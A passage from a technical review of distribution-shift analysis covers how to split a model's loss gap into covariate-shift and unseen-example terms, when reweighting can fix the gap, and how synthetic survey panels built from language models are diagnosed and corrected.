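Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, studied how well experimental results carry over from one site to another. They used 680 studies, across 65 sites and 25 hypotheses, from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. They usually estimated the average effect of a treatment, so their results concern differences between effects rather than between model losses.

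For each pair of sites, the researchers used the full data from one site and only the participants' characteristics from the other. They adjusted for differences in characteristics such as age, gender and education, then calculated an interval that should contain the second site's estimate 95% of the time if these explained the whole difference between the two estimates. The intervals contained it less often than that, and the adjustment did not reliably bring the estimates closer. Differences in the observed inputs did not fully explain the differences between sites, as with most of the performance drops in Liu and colleagues' data.

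Jin and colleagues then found a use for those differences. They measured covariate shift by how far the average of each characteristic had moved, in standard deviations, and combined the movements into one number:

$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \frac{(E_Q[X_k]-E_P[X_k])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_k)}},$$

where L is the number of characteristics. They measured the remaining, conditional shift in standard deviations too. In most comparisons it was smaller than t_X. An analyst who knows only the participants' characteristics at a new site can therefore use t_X to estimate how wrong the adjusted effect might be. For example, if t_X is 0.1, the part of the effect measure that the characteristics don't explain has a standard deviation of 2, and the adjusted effect is 0.30, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50. Intervals of this kind contained the actual estimate about 95% of the time for most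 hypotheses, and they were much narrower than intervals based on a worst case.

The conditional shift is smaller than the covariate shift but explains more of the difference between sites, because the shifts are measured in standard deviations of each part and the difference is measured in units of the effect. Suppose the characteristics explain 10% of the variance in the effect measure, whose standard deviation is 1. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the unexplained part 0.95. If each part moves by a tenth of its own standard deviation, in the same direction, they contribute 0.032 and 0.095 to the difference. The conditional shift therefore accounts for three-quarters of the difference, although the standardised shifts are equal.

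Jin and colleagues explain the pattern by modeling a site as a population in which many small, independent influences have made some kinds of people slightly more common and others slightly less. Under this model, observed and unobserved characteristics shift by similar amounts, so the size of the observed shift can be used to estimate the likely size of the unobserved one. The model is reasonable for laboratories that follow the same protocol, but they warn that it may fail when one site recruits students and another only middle-aged people.

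The move from California to Puerto Rico shows why the rule is risky for deployed models. White men make up 33% of one sample and 35% of the other, and the other groups by race and sex are also similar in size, yet the share of people earning over $50,000 falls from 41% to 11%. A prediction based on race and sex alone would greatly underestimate this change. Other inputs, such as occupation, may differ more, but two economies do not differ only through many small random influences.

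### Language models in place of survey respondents

Some companies and researchers now ask language models to answer surveys as if they were people with given characteristics. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) adapts DISDE to the errors of these synthetic panels. The synthetic panel replaces the training distribution, the real population replaces the target distribution, and the average answer replaces the average loss.

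A panel can be wrong for two reasons, which the paper calls "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT". For example, a company forecasting demand for a household product may have too many young city dwellers in its panel. Reweighting can correct this if the panel also contains enough of everyone else. But if the model overstates how much young city dwellers want to buy the product, the company needs answers from real customers.

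The two errors can cancel out in an average, and errors about different groups can too. Tigre and Souto cite an earlier study in which synthetic answers correlated with real voters' answers at 0.90 or more overall, but at only about 0.02 among political independents in 2020.

The paper examined two datasets that pair human answers with a language model's answers for the same people. In data from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters, the model's answers were poorly calibrated for some subgroups. In Twin-2K-500, a panel built from about 2,000 people's answers to some 500 questions, the tests found no failure on pricing questions for the full sample, but the panel did not meet the paper's standard for trust for particular subgroups or for tasks that measure behaviour.

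Correcting a panel requires more information than diagnosing its problems. Tigre and Souto's correction method needs a complete list of the real people invited to take part, a record of who responded, and the respondents' answers. It also assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to respond is unrelated to the answer, and that everyone invited had some chance of responding. The method starts from the model's predictions and uses the respondents' answers to estimate and remove the error. Neither ANES nor Twin-2K-500 records who was invited but did not respond, so the direct analyses could only diagnose problems.

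To test the correction, Tigre and Souto hid some of the human answers and tried to recover the average of the full set. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded characteristics, the bias was small and the confidence intervals were about right or too wide. When it depended on the answer itself, the estimates were substantially biased and the intervals usually missed the true average. An analyst with real survey data cannot tell from the recorded answers alone which case applies, so the correction depends on an assumption about why people did not respond.

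### Where strictly unseen examples end up

These studies differ in how they treat inputs found only in the target data, and this can change the conclusion. In credit risk, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* examines a fall in a model's KS statistic, the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who repay. It estimates how much of the fall comes from changed composition and covariate shift, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model.

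DISDE cannot split the KS statistic because it is not an average of losses. The three-group example still shows what such a remainder can contain. In that example, reweighting the training data can account for only 0.093 of the 0.270 rise in error, the same amount that Ñopo's split attributes to the change of mix within the overlap. The table compares three ways of accounting for the total rise.

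| Treatment of old people | Changed mix | Changed outcomes or degradation | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add DISDE's two X terms, as Liu and colleagues do | 0.220 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Restrict the target to the common support | 0.093 | 0.050 | 0.127 |
| Reweight the training data and call the rest degradation | 0.093 | 0.177 | 0 |

With the last treatment, degradation appears to be the larger part of the problem. About 72% of it comes from old people, who were absent from the training data, and only 0.050 from changed outcomes among the kinds of people who were present. In a loan portfolio, a new kind of borrower and changed behaviour among existing borrowers could likewise both appear as degradation.

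## When the covariate-shift and unseen-example terms can be treated alike

Liu and colleagues report the sum of the covariate-shift and unseen-example terms as the effect of a change in X. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) does the same when evaluating TabPFN v2, a pretrained neural network for tabular data, on shifted datasets. Cai and colleagues allow for this, writing that assigning an input to one term or the other may not be meaningful, and that in practice it may help to think of the two terms as "qualitatively similar".

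But Cai and colleagues also recommend reweighting when the covariate-shift term is large and collecting new data when the unseen-example term is large. An analyst choosing between these fixes therefore can't treat the terms as interchangeable. They don't say when the terms can be treated alike and when they must be kept separate, but much of the answer follows from their decomposition identity and from research on mismatched supports.

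### What adding the terms gains

The middle-aged group in the three-group example shows how arbitrary the allocation can be. This group makes up 20% of the training population, 45% of S and 40% of the target. Its share therefore rises by 25 points in the covariate-shift term and falls by 5 points in the unseen-example term, although the overall change from training to target is a 20-point rise. The terms also use different outcomes: the covariate-shift term uses those of P, and the unseen-example term uses those of Q. Cai and colleagues also call this difference "somewhat arbitrary".

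Adding the terms removes much of the arbitrariness:

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unseen examples}} = \text{loss gap} - E_S[R_Q-R_P].$$

The right-hand side depends on S only through the average of the change in risk, R_Q − R_P, so two choices of S give the same sum exactly when this average is the same under both. In the example, the model's error rises by 0.05 in both shared groups, so the sum is 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22 for every S. The covariate-shift term alone ranged from 0.035 to 0.160 across the four versions of S compared earlier.

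The sum is less stable when the change in outcomes affects some inputs more than others. If the error had risen by 0.10 among the young and not at all among the middle-aged, the loss gap would be 0.26, and the same four versions of S would give sums between 0.198 and 0.260. In general, if the change in risk lies between a and b at every shared input, the sum lies between the gap minus b and the gap minus a. The separate terms depend on how much the risk itself varies across inputs. Adding them is therefore most useful when the risk varies widely across inputs but the shift has changed it by a similar amount at all of them.

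The sum of DISDE's two terms can differ from the covariate-shift term of the two-way split that changes the input mix first, which Singh and colleagues describe as standard. That term is the loss gap minus E_Q[R_Q − R_P], which is the sum above with Q in place of S. The two are equal if the change in risk has the same average over Q and S. Only DISDE's sum is defined when the target includes inputs that the training data lack.

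### Why reweighting needs the right support

The main argument for keeping the terms separate is that reweighting cannot create training examples. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four ways the supports of the training and target data can relate. It defines support over input-outcome pairs, but age alone is enough to illustrate the cases.

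| Relation of the supports | Example | Reweighted training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Both populations include all ages | Equals the target loss |
| Training support is wider | Training data on all ages, target of adults only | Equals the target loss |
| Target support is wider | Training data stop at 25, target includes all ages | Too low |
| Partial overlap | Training data stop at 25, target starts at 18 | Too low |

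The last column gives two theorems, which hold for every model when the weights are the true density ratios. The "too low" result also requires a loss that is always positive, such as cross-entropy. Extra training inputs don't affect the weighted sum because their weight is zero, but the sum leaves out any test inputs missing from the training distribution.

In the three-group example, the target's error rate is 0.41. Fang and colleagues weight pairs of input and outcome, which requires labelled target data but also corrects for changed outcomes among the young and middle-aged. Even with perfect weights, the weighted training error would be 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.17. The remaining 0.24 comes from errors on old people.

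Their solution, generalised importance weighting, splits a small labelled sample from the target in two. A neural network first trains briefly on the training data to provide features. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns the region a single set of examples occupies, then finds the region of the training examples. Target examples inside that region determine the weights on the training data, while those outside it join the training set directly. If c is the share of the target inside the region, the model minimises

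$$c\,E_P[w\,\ell] + (1-c)\,E_{\text{outside}}[\ell],$$

where w is the density of the inside part of the target divided by the training density. This equals the target loss in all four cases. The formula that Fang and colleagues print uses the density of the whole target in w, which counts the share c twice. Their algorithm estimates the weights from the inside examples alone and so avoids the error.

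To test the method, they withheld parts of standard image datasets from training. The labelled target sample had two images per digit in the digit tasks and ten per kind of object in the last task. The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Training data | Target data | Reweighting | Pretraining, then target labels | Generalised weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
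| Odd or even digit | Digits 0–3 | Digits 0–9 | 80.5 | 88.3 | 95.2 |
| Odd or even digit | Digits 0–3 | Digits 2–9 | 75.1 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Which digit | Red digits | Red, green and blue digits | 39.5 | 80.4 | 93.9 |
| Which of 20 categories | Two kinds of object per category | Five kinds per category | 55.8 | 42.8 | 59.7 |

The coloured digits show the limit of reweighting most clearly. A model that recognised every red digit and guessed at the green and blue ones would be right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 40% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy that reweighting achieved. A variant with bounded weights, similar in form to those in DISDE, performed about the same, at 39.3%. Generalised weighting reached 93.9% with 20 labelled target images, about two-thirds of them green or blue.

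Part of that gain comes simply from training on target labels, which the reweighting methods used only to set the weights. A fairer comparison is with a network pretrained on the training data and then trained on the same target labels. Generalised weighting beat it by about 5 to 17 points. On the last task, though, a domain adaptation method that pulls together the features of images from the same category did better than generalised weighting, reaching 60.9%. In further tests with unequal class sizes, Fang and colleagues did not split the target sample, so those results are not evidence that splitting helps.

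These tasks are also unusually easy to split by support. The support vector machine's scores formed two separate peaks, one for familiar images and one for new ones. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in support are hard to detect once the distributions differ in other ways, and that their method needs a target sample that follows the target distribution exactly and is not too small. The method may also look better on new inputs than it is, because it uses the few new examples for both training and validation.

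### Novelty and changed outcomes at new inputs

Combining the terms into one "effect of a change in X" also assumes an answer to a question that the data leave open. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-by-two grid of squares, each containing points of one colour. The training data come from the two squares on the left, with red above blue. In one version of the target, the squares on the right repeat this pattern, and in another they reverse it. Reweighting gives both training squares the same weight, so it does not change which model fits best. A model with a horizontal boundary classifies every point correctly in the first version but only half of them in the second.

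In the second version, the right-hand side may always have had its own rule, which the model never had a chance to learn, or red may once have been above blue everywhere and the rule has since changed on the right. More data from the training distribution would not show which is true, because that distribution contains no outcomes on the right.

The same problem arises for old people in the three-group example. The lemma in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* implies that the training distribution does not determine what the model's error on them would have been with training outcomes. DISDE puts the error on old people in the unseen-example term by definition, which is harmless as long as that term keeps its own name. But if an analyst adds it to the covariate-shift term and calls the sum an effect of changed inputs, the analyst is claiming more than the data can support.

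The same limit applies to methods that estimate target error. *ODD* (2025) treats the region where the source and target distributions overlap separately from the rest of the target. One of its assumptions bounds the target error using the disagreement between two classifiers, measured only outside the overlap.

### Dividing the unseen-example term by support

Keeping the terms apart does not fully separate familiar inputs from new ones, because the unseen-example term contains both. Cai and colleagues do not divide it further, but one more intermediate average is enough. Let Q_C be the target distribution of inputs restricted to the common support and rescaled to add up to one. Then

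$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q] = \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_{Q_C}[R_Q]}_{\text{strictly unseen inputs}} + \underbrace{E_{Q_C}[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{changed mix of familiar inputs}}.$$

In the example, Q_C is one-third young and two-thirds middle-aged, and the model's average error over it is 0.283. The unseen-example term splits into a strictly unseen part, 0.410 − 0.283 = 0.127, and a familiar part, 0.283 − 0.241 = 0.042. About a quarter of the term comes from groups that the training data contained.

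The earlier calculation for this example attributed 0.144 to old people and 0.025 to the familiar groups, because it compared each group's error with the average error over S. Both divisions are exact, but the one through Q_C has the advantage that its strictly unseen part does not depend on S. That part is also the last component of Ñopo's wage split.

| Formula for S | Covariate-shift term | Familiar part of the unseen-example term | Sum of these two | Strictly unseen part |
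|---|---|---|---|---|
| pq/(p+q) | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.093 | 0.127 |
| min(p, q) | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.093 | 0.127 |
| p+q, ε up to 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.127 |
| p+q, ε from just above 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.160 | −0.067 | 0.093 | 0.127 |

The sum of 0.093 is the same for every S only because R_Q − R_P is the same in both shared groups, whereas the 0.127 would be the same for every S even if R_Q − R_P differed between those groups. Estimating the strictly unseen part requires only the losses on target records and a rule for deciding which inputs count as unseen. With 1,000 target records, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.013.

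Given the table, a possible compromise between merging and separating the terms is to add the two familiar parts together and report the strictly unseen part on its own. This separates inputs that reweighting can account for from inputs that it can't.

This line separates two census tests that look alike in the original terms. The unseen-example term was the largest of the three both when the training data excluded everyone over 25 (17.21 points) and when it only over-represented younger people (5.15 points). In the first test, S has the same distribution as the young part of the target, so the familiar part is zero and the whole term is strictly unseen. In the second, the training data included all ages, so if no other combination of census entries was missing, the whole 5.15 points belongs to the familiar part. Those 5.15 points and the covariate-shift term of 2.03 make up 7.18 of the 7.45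 points lost.

That diagnosis points to reweighting, which did help in this test, although the unexplained size of the gain makes it weak support.

Splitting by support also reveals effects that cancel out in a merged figure. When Cai and colleagues compared two overlapping age groups, the two terms had opposite signs, so adding them would hide part of both changes. The same would happen in the three-group example if the model's error on old people were 0.10 instead of 0.60. The two X terms would then be 0.051 and −0.031. Their sum is only 0.020, so the changed mix of people would seem hardly to matter. Splitting by support gives 0.093 for the familiar groups and −0.073 for old people. The model would be doing clearly worse on the familiar part of the target, but its low error on the new cases would offset most of that loss in the sum.

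Under this division, as in Ñopo's matching, even a very small number of training examples puts a group inside the support. If one training record in 1,000 came from an old person, old people would be inside the support and the 0.127 would move to the familiar part. Reweighting would then be possible in principle, but each old person's record would need a weight of 400, and 1,000 training records would have an effective sample size of about six. It is more useful to count an input as unseen whenever the training data contain too few similar examples to learn from. This requires a cut-off, which was also the drawback of one of the formulas for S, but here the analyst can base it on how many examples a model needs.

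An experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests treating target examples as new when it is unclear whether they are new or familiar. In the task with odd and even digits, they added noise to 20% of the training labels and deliberately misclassified some target examples. Treating 70% of the new examples as familiar lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 86.8%, while treating 70% of the familiar examples as new lowered it only to about 93.5%. The first error is worse because it makes the method behave more like ordinary reweighting.

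### Choosing a reading

An analyst can use the merged figure to judge whether inputs or outcomes account for most of a loss if the two populations overlap well. To check the overlap, Cai and colleagues suggest looking at the domain classifier's probabilities. If the classifier identifies the origin of most records correctly and with high confidence, the populations may share few inputs. The change in risk must also be fairly even across the shared inputs. The analyst can check this by recomputing the concept-shift term with a second formula for S, since any change in that term appears in the merged figure with the opposite sign.

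Tigre and Souto merge the covariate-shift and unseen-example terms into one figure for their synthetic survey panels. They assume that the panel covers every kind of person in the target, which rules out strictly unseen inputs, but some of their cases still have poor overlap. When they compared a language model's answers with how young Democrats rate the Democratic Party, the merged figure accounted for 11.5 points of the 33.1-point difference, but the effective sample size was only 11% of the nominal one. We cannot tell from the 11.5 points alone whether reweighting the panel could remove that part of the difference.

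To choose between reweighting and collecting new labels, the analyst needs to know how much of the gap comes from inside and outside the training support, and what effective sample size reweighting would leave. In the three-group example, reweighting 1,000 training records to match the target's mix of young and middle-aged people leaves an effective size of about 424. Reweighting is therefore feasible for these two groups, whose changed mix accounts for 0.093 of the gap. To address the 0.127 that comes from old people, the analyst needs labelled examples of old people.

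These rules follow from the algebra, but neither Cai and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested them as a way of choosing repairs. The rules also leave out the concept-shift term. If that term is large, the analyst may need new labels for familiar inputs as well, no matter how good the overlap is.
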